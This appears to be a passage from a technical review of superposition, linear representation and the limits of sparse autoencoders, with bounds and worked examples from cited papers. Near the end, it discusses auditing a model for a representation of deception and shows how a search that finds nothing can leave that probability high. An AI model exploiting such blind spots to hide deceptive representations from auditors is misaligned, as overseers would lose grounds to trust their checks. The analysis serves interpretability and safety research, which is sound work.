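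To test the idea on real text, Prieto and colleagues removed common function words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the 10,000 most frequent words that remained. Each word is a feature with value 1 if it appears anywhere in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. They trained the ReLU network on about 1.6 million passages to recover each passage's feature values. This bag-of-words data has realistic correlations, and the researchers know every feature, which they would not in a language model.

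With 200 dimensions and no weight decay, the directions for words with related meanings, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The theory predicts this pattern, since related words tend to occur in the same passages. Templeton and colleagues had found similar clusters among the SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and independent features in superposition wouldn't explain them.

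The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. The two strongest principal components of the month data form a circle before any training. Seasonal words lie near their months, so "December" adds to the output for "Christmas" when both are present. If a passage mentions every month, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance of the months, so they meet the definition of linear superposition. The circle agrees with the derivation of circles from co-occurrence in word embeddings, but this network could have used its ReLU to store the months in opposed pairs.

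The network combined the two strategies to reconstruct words connected with the Beatles. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely recovered it. On real passages, it explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles". Passages with similar words but without "Beatles" could produce false positives, which the negative offset and ReLU suppressed.

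A word's frequency also affects which strategy it depends on. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. The 522 most frequent words passed with a linear decoder, and 4,073 others passed only with a nonlinear one. In wider layers, the month directions became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. A single layer can therefore contain features at different stages of the transition, so no single angle or fraction of a dimension describes them all.

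### Circles and maps without correlations

Such shapes can also have causes other than correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous US cities, for example whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so the data had no correlations that would put nearby cities together. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities nevertheless predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions in each city's vector, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, whereas removing only those directions reduced it to 22%.

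A network needs only two directions, one for each coordinate, to store the locations of 1,000 cities on a map. Some researchers call such coordinates value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features such as whether a word occurs. A researcher who counted each city as a separate feature would find many more features than dimensions, although the network may store only two numbers. Like linearity, superposition therefore depends on what we count as features.

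### Overlap in the presence of correlation

For sparse and independent features, the best arrangement keeps overlaps small or negative, and two close directions suggest a shortage of dimensions. With correlated features, close directions may instead reflect how often the features occur together. But Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when each strategy dominates, and their network reconstructs lists of words instead of predicting the next word.

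Correlation also complicates experiments on single features. The bag-of-words network recovered "Beatles" fairly well in context, but produced almost no output for it when that word was activated alone. If language models store features in the same way, steering along one direction could fail because the related features that normally support it are absent.

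## How many features a linear readout can recover

The best arrangement of feature directions, which training may not find, sets an upper limit on how many features can be recovered. This limit depends on how many features are active at once and on how a later layer, or a researcher, reads them. Below, m is the number of features, d the number of dimensions and k the largest number of features active on one input.

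### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. To see why, build m vectors by setting each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d at random. Every vector has length 1, and the inner product of two of them is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, its size exceeds μ with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). Some choice of signs must therefore keep every inner product within μ as long as m is at most

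exp(dμ²/4).

For μ = 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, because doubling d squares the number.

This result limits the overlap of each pair, but interference adds up when several features are active. If 20 features are fully on and each has an inner product of 0.1 with the direction of a feature that is off, the readout of that feature is 2, twice what it should be if the feature were fully on.

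### What a linear readout costs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two assumptions that researchers often treat as one. The first, linear representation, is Elhage and colleagues' condition, here written h = Az, where z contains the feature values and the columns aᵢ of A are the feature directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · h is within ε of zᵢ. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions h needs to satisfy both assumptions if the probes must work for every z with at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. The table compares their bounds with a classical result on nonlinear recovery, leaving out constant factors.

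| | Order of d | For m = 1,000,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for linear recovery | k² log m | 5,500 |
| Necessary for linear recovery | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 1,400 |
| Enough for nonlinear recovery | k log(m/k) | 220 |

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant, uses the random directions above and reads each feature with its own direction. If no inner product between two directions exceeds ε/k, then k active features can't shift any readout by more than ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the packing bound gives d = 4k² log m/ε². For ε = ½, the factor 4/ε² is 16, which raises 5,500 to about 88,000, so the table's numbers are useful for comparison but not as actual widths.

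The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions and probes. The inner products bᵢ · aⱼ form an m × m matrix C. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries in row i are the interference on feature i. If 2k of these were larger than ε/k in size, at least k would have the same sign. Turning on those k features would move the readout of feature i more than ε from zero while feature i was off. Each row therefore has fewer than 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size.

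By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, we can then choose about m/4k features that have no large entries between them. The submatrix of C for these features is close to an identity matrix. Alon proved in 2003 that an n × n matrix with 1 on the diagonal and entries of size at most η elsewhere has rank at least of order log n / (η² log(1/η)). Taking η close to ε/k and n close to m/4k gives the lower bound in the table. C is a product of matrices with inner dimension d, so its rank is at most d, and d must be at least as large as this bound. For a million features with 20 active, the theorem covers tolerances above 0.2.

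Nonlinear recovery needs fewer dimensions because it can use sparsity separately for each input. Basis pursuit finds the list z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies Az′ = h. For suitable matrices A, this recovers every k-sparse z exactly. But it requires solving an optimization problem for each input, whereas a linear probe applies the same weighted sum to every input.

### Every input or almost every input

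The required width grows as k² because the probes must work on every input. The lower bound relies on the k features that interfere most with one readout, and that combination may hardly ever occur. On a typical input with unrelated features, positive and negative interference partly cancel. With random directions, the interference on each readout has a standard deviation of at most √(k/d). Hoeffding's inequality then shows that 3,100 dimensions are enough to keep all million readouts within ½ of their correct values on at least 99% of inputs, compared with 88,000 for all inputs. This smaller width grows in proportion to k.

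A language model's training loss is an average, so interference among features that almost never occur together adds little to it. The worst-case bound matters more if features that interfere with one another tend to occur together.

The number of features a linear readout can recover also depends on how error is measured. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that for m uncorrelated features with equal variance in d dimensions, linear readouts can explain at most d/m of the total variance, whatever the features' directions. With 3,100 dimensions and a million features, that is 0.3%, even though applying a threshold of ½ to the readouts would almost always identify correctly which features are on. The two measures differ because a feature that is on in 20 of a million inputs has a variance of only 0.00002, while the variance of the interference is about 0.006. A researcher who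 judges linear probes by explained variance could therefore conclude that a layer lacks features that a threshold would detect.

### Consequences for probes and SAEs

Adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe doesn't avoid the lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove a version of the bound for binary features that covers probes applying any increasing function to bᵢ · h plus an offset. Such a function can't reverse the order of two inner products, so it separates "on" from "off" only if a threshold on the inner product already does.

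The hidden units of an SAE have this form, so an SAE needs linear representation for its dictionary and linear accessibility for its encoder. If a layer has enough dimensions for linear representation but not for linear accessibility, its activations may be sparse sums of fixed directions even though no encoder of this kind detects all the features reliably. Linear probes would fail on some inputs for the same reason. Elhage and colleagues' argument that neurons can easily read linear codes has the same limit.

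Nor do the angles between feature directions show whether a linear probe can read them. What matters is that each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Suppose c₁, c₂ and so on are nearly perpendicular unit vectors, and a* and b* are two further vectors nearly perpendicular to these and to each other. Garg and colleagues set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

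With λ ≈ 10, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.99, and each feature's direction has a cosine of only about 0.01 with its own probe. The probes still work if the cᵢ are close enough to perpendicular, because bᵢ · aᵢ is then close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ is close to 0. An SAE's encoder and dictionary vectors for the same feature can therefore differ without either being wrong. But if all directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each feature's direction and probe must nearly coincide.

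### Computing with stored features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute new features as well as store them, namely the logical AND of every pair of m binary features. The obvious solution is one neuron per pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes about 50 million neurons for 10,000 features. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 before the ReLU, so it outputs a positive value when at least two features in its subset are on. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

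Suppose there are 100,000 neurons, and each neuron's subset includes each feature with probability 0.02. Any two features then share about 40 neurons. If four features are on, the average readout for a pair is 1.04 when both of its features are on, 0.06 when one is, and 0.002 when neither is.

A guarantee for every pair and every sparse input requires a much wider layer. The width in the proof grows like log⁸ m. For a million features, that is about 25 billion neurons (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants), compared with 500 billion pairs. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly like √m.

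The construction also requires readout errors to be small. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can be linearly separable in one layer even when no single additional layer of ReLU neurons can make their AND linearly separable. A probe that barely classifies a feature correctly is therefore weak evidence that the network can compute with that feature.

Even random weights can make combinations readable. For binary features, the expression

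½ [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. A wide random layer has many neurons with each of these patterns of signs. Hänni and colleagues prove that, on sparse inputs, such a layer makes the AND of every pair linearly readable with a small error. A successful probe for "written in French and about sport" therefore doesn't show that the network learned this combination or uses it. They suggest that this could explain why Marks found in 2024 that probes can read arbitrary exclusive-or combinations of concepts in language models.

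### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound on the number of weights a network needs by counting the tasks it could be given. Suppose we want to be able to set a network's weights so that it outputs a million features in any order we choose. Each of the 1,000,000! orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires about 2.3 million weights, roughly the number in a matrix connecting 1,500 neurons to 1,500 others.

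In general, computing m features with a fixed number of layers and fixed weight precision requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. A layer with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute chosen lists of pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m · log m neurons, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

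The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large family. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the task of Hänni and colleagues is always the same, so their network can use fewer neurons because its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. A trained language model also computes one fixed set of functions, and these might have a short description. The bound is therefore a more direct limit on what an architecture could be trained to do than on the number of features in a particular model.

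### A trained example that had another explanation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues appeared to have found an example in a trained network. Their network of 50 ReLU neurons learned to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the others.

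In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat and colleagues trace this advantage to an unintended part of the task. The network had a fixed random embedding and a connection that bypassed the neurons, which together mixed the features slightly. The neurons were in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a fixed mixing matrix. The advantage disappeared when they removed M, even if they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. The low loss came from fitting the mixture, so it wasn't evidence that 50 neurons were computing 100 functions.

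*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a later experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) that removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still computed half of the functions and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 approximately. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons switched the network's strongest output to the second feature in every pair tested.

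The loss matters because higher powers penalize large errors more. If the error is 1 on half the features and 0 on the rest, the mean squared error and the mean fourth-power error are both 0.5. If the error is 0.8 on every feature, the mean squared error rises to 0.64, but the mean fourth-power error falls to 0.41. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on the loss. Neither experiment tested cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

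### Measuring superposition in trained networks

To measure superposition in a language model, researchers must first identify its features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated tokens as the features and studied their vectors in the output layer. In their toy model, as in that of Guo and colleagues, loss under strong superposition is inversely proportional to width. They also fitted the losses of openly available language models and found that loss scaled as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

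Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the token vectors in the output layer must overlap. For 50,000 vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared overlap must be at least 0.00022, and for random vectors it is 1/d, or 0.00024. An overlap close to 1/d therefore hardly distinguishes a trained layer from a random one. The exponent is better evidence because it could have been different, but other mechanisms might produce a similar value. A stronger test would change the width or the feature statistics and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss. The method also assumes that tokens are the relevant features, which is reasonable at the output but not in the middle layers.

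Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAEs to estimate the number of features in a layer. They compute each SAE unit's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, then the effective number of features

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active units give F = 4, but if their shares of the total activity are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F is 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a result above 1 as superposition. In toy models with known features, their estimates correlated at 0.94 with a measure based on the weights.

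F is accurate only if the SAE correctly divides the activations into features. In the earlier example of a layer with two dense features, an SAE had a lower loss when it gave each of the four inputs its own unit. That SAE's F would be 3.95, although the correct number is 2. F also leaves out any features that the SAE misses.

The measure doesn't indicate superposition in every network. For networks trained on algorithmic tasks, Bereska and colleagues found no more effective features than neurons, and they suggest that the inputs weren't sparse enough for superposition. They also tested the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If it does, adversarial training should reduce superposition. F fell in some networks but rose in others, especially those with plenty of neurons for a simple task. The increases count against the prediction only if the SAEs recovered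 the features equally well before and after adversarial training. The measure can't test linearity or sparsity, because the SAE assumes both.

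## When dictionary learning recovers the features a network uses

Even if linearity, sparsity and superposition all hold in a layer, an SAE can reconstruct the layer's activations from a few active units and still learn the wrong directions, because several dictionaries may fit the same activations. Older work on sparse coding gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits.

### When only one dictionary fits

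As before, let h = Az, where the m columns of A are the feature directions and at most k of the feature values in z are nonzero. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that under two conditions, any exact description of the same activations that uses m directions, at most k at a time, has the same directions and values as the original, up to order and scale. The activations never determine order or scale, since reordering the directions along with their values, or doubling a direction and halving its values, leaves h unchanged.

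The first condition is that different lists z with at most k nonzero values give different activations. If there are at least 2k features, this requires any 2k columns of A to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least 2k dimensions. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The second condition is that the data contain enough inputs for every combination of k features.

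The proof for k = 1 uses one input for each feature, with only that feature on. Any other dictionary that reproduces these inputs with one active element each must have an element parallel to each feature direction. Two features can't share an element, because the first condition rules out parallel feature directions. The m features therefore correspond one-to-one with the m elements. For k = 2, the inputs with features 1 and 2 on fill a plane, those with features 1 and 3 on fill another, and these planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. A dictionary that reproduces all the planes must also reproduce the lines where they meet.

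Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 random inputs for each combination of k active features are enough to recover the features. For ten features with two active at a time, that is 3 × 45 = 135 inputs. For a million features with 20 active, it is about 10¹⁰³. Fewer may well be enough, but the theorem requires every combination. No corpus contains them all, so the theorem doesn't cover a language model's activations. It also assumes exact reconstruction and a dictionary of the right size, whereas researchers training an SAE have to guess how many units it needs.

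### Two dictionaries for the same data

Missing combinations can make the true dictionary impossible to identify. Suppose a layer represents four features along four perpendicular axes. Features 1 and 2 occur only together, with feature 1 always the stronger, and the same is true of features 3 and 4. The data then contain only two of the six possible pairs. An alternative dictionary keeps the directions of features 1 and 3 but replaces that of feature 2 with the diagonal between features 1 and 2, and that of feature 4 with the diagonal between features 3 and 4. The table compares the two dictionaries on inputs with features 1 and 2 on:

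| Strengths of features 1 and 2 | Total activity, true dictionary | Code in the alternative dictionary (feature 1, diagonal) | Total activity, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 and 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2 and 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 1 and 2.83 | 3.83 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly with two active units, so neither the error nor the number of active units can distinguish them. The L1 penalty can, but it is lower for the wrong dictionary. An input with only features 2 and 3 on would show which one is wrong, because the wrong dictionary needs three elements to describe that input, one of them with a negative value.

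Hierarchies of concepts create a similar problem. Every text about dogs is also about animals, so an SAE can activate one fewer unit by adding the animal direction to its "dog" vector and leaving its "animal" unit off whenever a dog appears. Bal explains that Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called feature absorption, in SAEs trained on language models, and that changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not remove it.

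### A recovery theorem for SAE training

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) limits how often features occur together, rather than requiring every combination of features to occur. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature must be well below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. For a million features, that limit is one in a thousand. Each input may also contain only a small, fixed number of features, features must be reasonably strong when they are on, and their directions must be nearly perpendicular. Any two decompositions that meet these conditions have approximately the same directions, except that one may split a feature of the other into several parts.

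Language probably violates the limit on co-occurrence, because far more than one in a thousand texts about royalty mention a crown or a palace. The limit also seems to matter in practice, because when Chen and colleagues simulated 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features their SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

The training method adjusts the offset of each SAE unit until the unit is active on a chosen fraction p of inputs. The recovery theorem covers a simplified version with fixed offsets, random feature directions and output weights so small that the units don't affect one another. If the SAE is wide enough, every feature has a unit that by chance starts out closer to it than to any other feature. Training widens this gap, much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, and after a fixed number of steps the unit and the feature are almost perfectly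 aligned.

"Wide enough" means at least about

m · (1/p)^(1/c²)

units, where c is roughly the strength a feature reaches in its stronger appearances, with each input's feature values scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If three equally strong features are on at a time, c² is ⅓. For 384 features and p = 1%, the formula gives 384 million units. In simulations where the units did affect one another, three units per feature or fewer were enough. Once a unit has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so other units stop moving towards it. The theorem leaves this effect out.

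The choice of p also determines which features an SAE can find. According to the theory, recovering a feature that occurs on a fraction f of inputs requires a unit that is active on more than f but less than about √f of them. For a feature that occurs on one input in 10,000, the unit must be active on between one in 10,000 and about one in 100. In a simulation where half of the features were rarer than the rest, recovery fell markedly once the rare features' frequency was below 30% of the others'. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the units into groups with different values of p. This method recovered many of the rare features even when their frequency was less than 10% of the others'.

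They believe theirs is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the features. The proof doesn't apply to the SAEs in most interpretability research, which use an L1 penalty or the TopK rule. TopK keeps the k most active units on each input and sets the rest to zero.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong values

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE that encodes and decodes with the same weights and has no offsets or penalty. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions gives the three features the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second value is 80% too low, the third feature is missed, and the first wrongly appears to be the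 strongest.

The reconstruction is still perfect. If e is the list of errors in the feature values, the SAE's loss measures ‖Ae‖² rather than ‖e‖². Here e = (0, 0.8, 0.8), and the two errors cancel in the activation.

Such errors disappear when features are so rare that at most one is on at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary then minimizes the loss and gives the right feature values, provided no two directions have a positive inner product. They also claim that it is the only minimum if the SAE has as many units as there are features, but four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are a counterexample. Four units along the diagonals of the plane also reconstruct every activation perfectly, although each feature activates two units at a strength of 0.71. An L1 penalty would rule out the diagonals, because each feature would produce a total activity of 1.41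 instead of 1. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy the condition on inner products, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow.

Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction error in dimensions where more features interfere. They tested this on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using variance to guide the weights. They measured the results with an automatic interpretability score, in which one language model describes when a unit is active and another uses the description to predict the unit's activity on new text. The average score rose by 3.8 percentage points. This shows that the units became easier to describe, but not that they moved closer to the network's own features. No weighting can recover the values of two opposed features from their difference, either.

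### The cost of a simple encoder

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE has to compute each feature value in one step, as a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this can't always give exact values if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active at once.

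Let Cᵢⱼ be the input that unit i receives when only feature j is on, with value 1. Exact recovery requires Cᵢᵢ = 1. When features i and j are both on, unit i receives Cᵢᵢ + Cᵢⱼ, which must also be 1, so Cᵢⱼ = 0. This holds for every pair, so C is the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But C is the same kind of matrix as in Garg and colleagues' lower bound, so its rank is at most d, and so exact recovery requires m ≤ d. Basis pursuit and sparse coding avoid this limit because they optimize the code separately for each input.

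The proof is about recovering exact values on every input, and the bounds on linear readouts show that approximate recovery is much easier. O'Neill and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy the SAE loses in simulations with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. Sparse coding's values correlated with the true values over 10% more strongly than the SAE's did. Its dictionary was also about 10% better, so a weak encoder can make the learned directions worse as well as the values.

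O'Neill and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 16,896 elements on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. When they gave the encoder an extra hidden layer, the median interpretability score was 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. A more flexible encoder might compute properties that the network never computed, which is also the problem with unrestricted probes. They consider this worry overly restrictive, because a transformer's activations already result from many rounds of nonlinear computation. Their scores can't show whether the network computed a property, since one that only the encoder computed could be just as easy to describe.

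### What each design assumes about concepts

An encoder's form also limits which concepts its units can pick out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe common encoders as projections. The encoder first computes a weighted sum for each unit, which gives a list v, and then replaces v with the nearest point in a permitted set S:

argmin over π in S of ‖π − v‖².

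For a ReLU, S contains all lists without negative entries. For TopK, the lists must also have at most k nonzero entries.

A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the inputs with the concept from those without it. Under TopK, whether a unit is active also depends on the other units' pre-activations, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape. But in a TopK encoder without offsets, doubling an activation vector doubles every pre-activation, so their ranking doesn't change and the same units are active. The encoder therefore can't assign separate units to concepts that differ only in the length of the activation vector, as in an onion code.

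TopK also allows the same number of active units for every input. If representing the day of the week takes two units and representing the truth of a statement takes one, k = 1 loses part of the weekday and k = 2 adds an unnecessary unit for truth. Hindupur and colleagues report that, on both artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their built-in assumptions. They designed another SAE, SpaDE, that found some of the missed concepts. Choosing the right SAE therefore requires some knowledge of the geometry it is supposed to reveal.

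### Repeating the training

If only one dictionary fits the activations and training finds it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same directions. Chen and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 and found that the features TopK SAEs learn depend heavily on the random seed.

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on activations from computer code, then looked for each unit's closest match in two further runs. TopK produced a smaller share of units with a match above 0.9 cosine similarity than their own method did. They also rate SAEs with an L1 penalty as consistent across runs, though worse at combining sparsity with accurate reconstruction. On this evidence, the instability comes at least partly from the training method rather than from the activations.

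Agreement between runs doesn't show that the directions are right. In the example with four features, the L1 penalty favours the diagonal over the true direction, so it could lead every run to the same mistake. Runs can also disagree when all their directions are right. Suppose a network has a million features and each SAE has 100,000 units. If each run learned a random 100,000 of the true features, two runs would share only about 10% of them. Each SAE would also miss 90% of the network's features, which is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list.

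### Random networks and random dictionaries

The uniqueness theorem may explain the result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap and colleagues. Suppose the data have the form x = Mz, with sparse z, and an untrained layer multiplies them by a random matrix R. The activations are then RMz, a sparse sum of the columns of RM with the same feature values z. If RM meets the theorem's conditions, dictionary learning recovers z even though the network has learned nothing.

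Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment of this kind. Researchers used a random matrix to compress patches of natural images to half their original dimension, then applied sparse coding to the result. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but correlating the sparse codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The sparse structure came from the images, and the random matrix preserved it.

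A random transformer is more complicated because it has nonlinear layers, but its residual stream still carries each token's random embedding forward. An SAE could therefore plausibly find units that respond to particular words. Such units are easy to describe, so sparse, interpretable units are weak evidence that training produced the features. Stronger evidence would be a kind of unit that appears in the trained network but not in the random one.

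The method itself can also produce good scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 study in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, and their high scores can't be due to directions learned from the network.

A random baseline also helps to interpret Bal's experiments, in which the true features are known. The network had 8 dimensions and represented 22 features well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 units on it and counted a feature as found if some dictionary vector had a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign:

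| Active units (k) | Reconstruction loss | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

By this criterion, 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would recover about 11% of the features. The SAE with the best reconstruction therefore did no better than chance, while the SAE with the worst reconstruction recovered every feature. An SAE with more active units can more easily reconstruct an activation without having the right directions.

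An SAE can also find a feature's direction but fail to detect the feature. The matching units for 2 of the 22 features never became active when the feature was present in a well-trained SAE, and the same happened for 17 in a deliberately poor one. One cause is that some features point in opposite directions. If the sign is ignored, a vector along one of them matches both, but its unit responds to only one. Researchers could still steer the other feature by subtracting the vector, but they couldn't use the unit to detect it. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small with 83 concepts. Only 7 had a matching direction, and one of these had an inactive unit.

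### Measures that disagree

When the true features are unknown, researchers have to rely on indirect measures of an SAE's quality. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several of these measures on SAEs trained on image-patch representations from three vision models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, using three collections of photographs. To score a unit, they had a model caption the patches. A language model then inferred the unit's concept from five images that strongly activated it and predicted its activity on ten others, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. They checked this method in a user study.

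The standard measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the overlap between dictionary vectors, did not correlate with this score or with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that a large, sparse and nearly perpendicular dictionary may be necessary for interpretable concepts but is not sufficient. Even a good interpretability score can come from a random network, so none of these measures can show that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

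### How SAE researchers respond

Some researchers blame particular SAEs rather than dictionary learning itself. Chen and colleagues think better training can reduce instability, O'Neill and colleagues recommend stronger encoders, and Hindupur and colleagues want designs that fit the geometry of the concepts. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues in which groups of SAE features were very stable across training runs, so groups might be a better unit of analysis than single directions. Cui and colleagues concede more, regarding SAEs as tools for approximation whose units are mixtures of overlapping features.

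Another response is that SAEs do better than simpler methods on the same activations. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work on Pythia-70M in which SAE features were less polysemantic than directions found by principal or independent component analysis, particularly in early layers. This shows that the gain depends on how the directions are chosen. But if the data's sparsity survives in a random network, SAEs could have the same advantage there.

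The content of the features may be better evidence. O'Neill and colleagues point out that SAEs have extracted abstract features from language models that respond to the same concept in several languages, and in both text and images. A network with random weights has no mechanism that would give an English phrase and its Japanese translation similar activations, so a unit that responds to both is hard to explain without training. Researchers could test this by training identical SAEs on a trained and a random version of the same model, then counting the units that respond to both a phrase and a translation that shares no tokens with it. Many more such units in the trained model would show that training created the shared representation, though only an intervention could show that the model uses it.

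## Whether interpretability needs a theory of its assumptions

Researchers used linear probes and SAEs before most of these derivations existed, and many would go on using them if every derivation failed. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether they want to find a concept inside a network, steer the network with it, or certify that the network doesn't represent it. Finding a concept produces a candidate direction and steering produces a change in behaviour, both of which researchers can check. Certifying that a concept is absent relies on a search that found nothing, so it depends much more on the assumptions behind the search.

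### An audit that finds nothing

Suppose an auditor searches a model for a direction that represents deception, finds none, and reports that the model doesn't represent deception. On the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, only some features have directions, and deception may not be among them. The report is therefore justified only if something close to the strong form is true and the search can find nearly all the directions that exist.

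Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model represents deception, and let s be the probability that the search would find it if it were there. If the search never gives a false alarm, the probability that the model represents deception after all is

p(1 − s)/(1 − ps).

For p = 50%, this gives:

| Chance that the search finds deception if present (s) | Probability of deception after finding nothing |
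|---|---|
| 99% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 8% | 48% |

The last row corresponds to a real measurement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Nobody can measure s this way in a language model, because nobody has a list of the true features.

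Success on known concepts doesn't supply the missing number. Suppose a search finds 95% of the features that have directions and none of the others, and that 60% of all features have directions. Then s is 57% for a feature picked at random, but a benchmark of concepts with known directions would give 95%. An auditor who relied on the benchmark would put the remaining probability of deception at 5%, when it should be 30%.

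Lee and colleagues have a related complaint about how researchers use the linear representation hypothesis. Their classification of the literature lists nearly 40 papers that assume it to justify a linear method, two that test it statistically and one that studies when it holds. Papers often support the assumption with results about other layers or unrelated features, which in their view turns the hypothesis into a slogan and makes the resulting claims unfalsifiable. For example, a theorem about gender in the last layer and a successful probe for sentiment in a middle layer are not evidence about deception, though an auditor might cite both.

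This complaint matters less for finding a concept. Lee and colleagues accept that a result about a particular model is still a valid observation even if the hypothesis is false. But the researcher would no longer have a reason for not trying a nonlinear method, which might have worked better.

### Bounding what a tool misses

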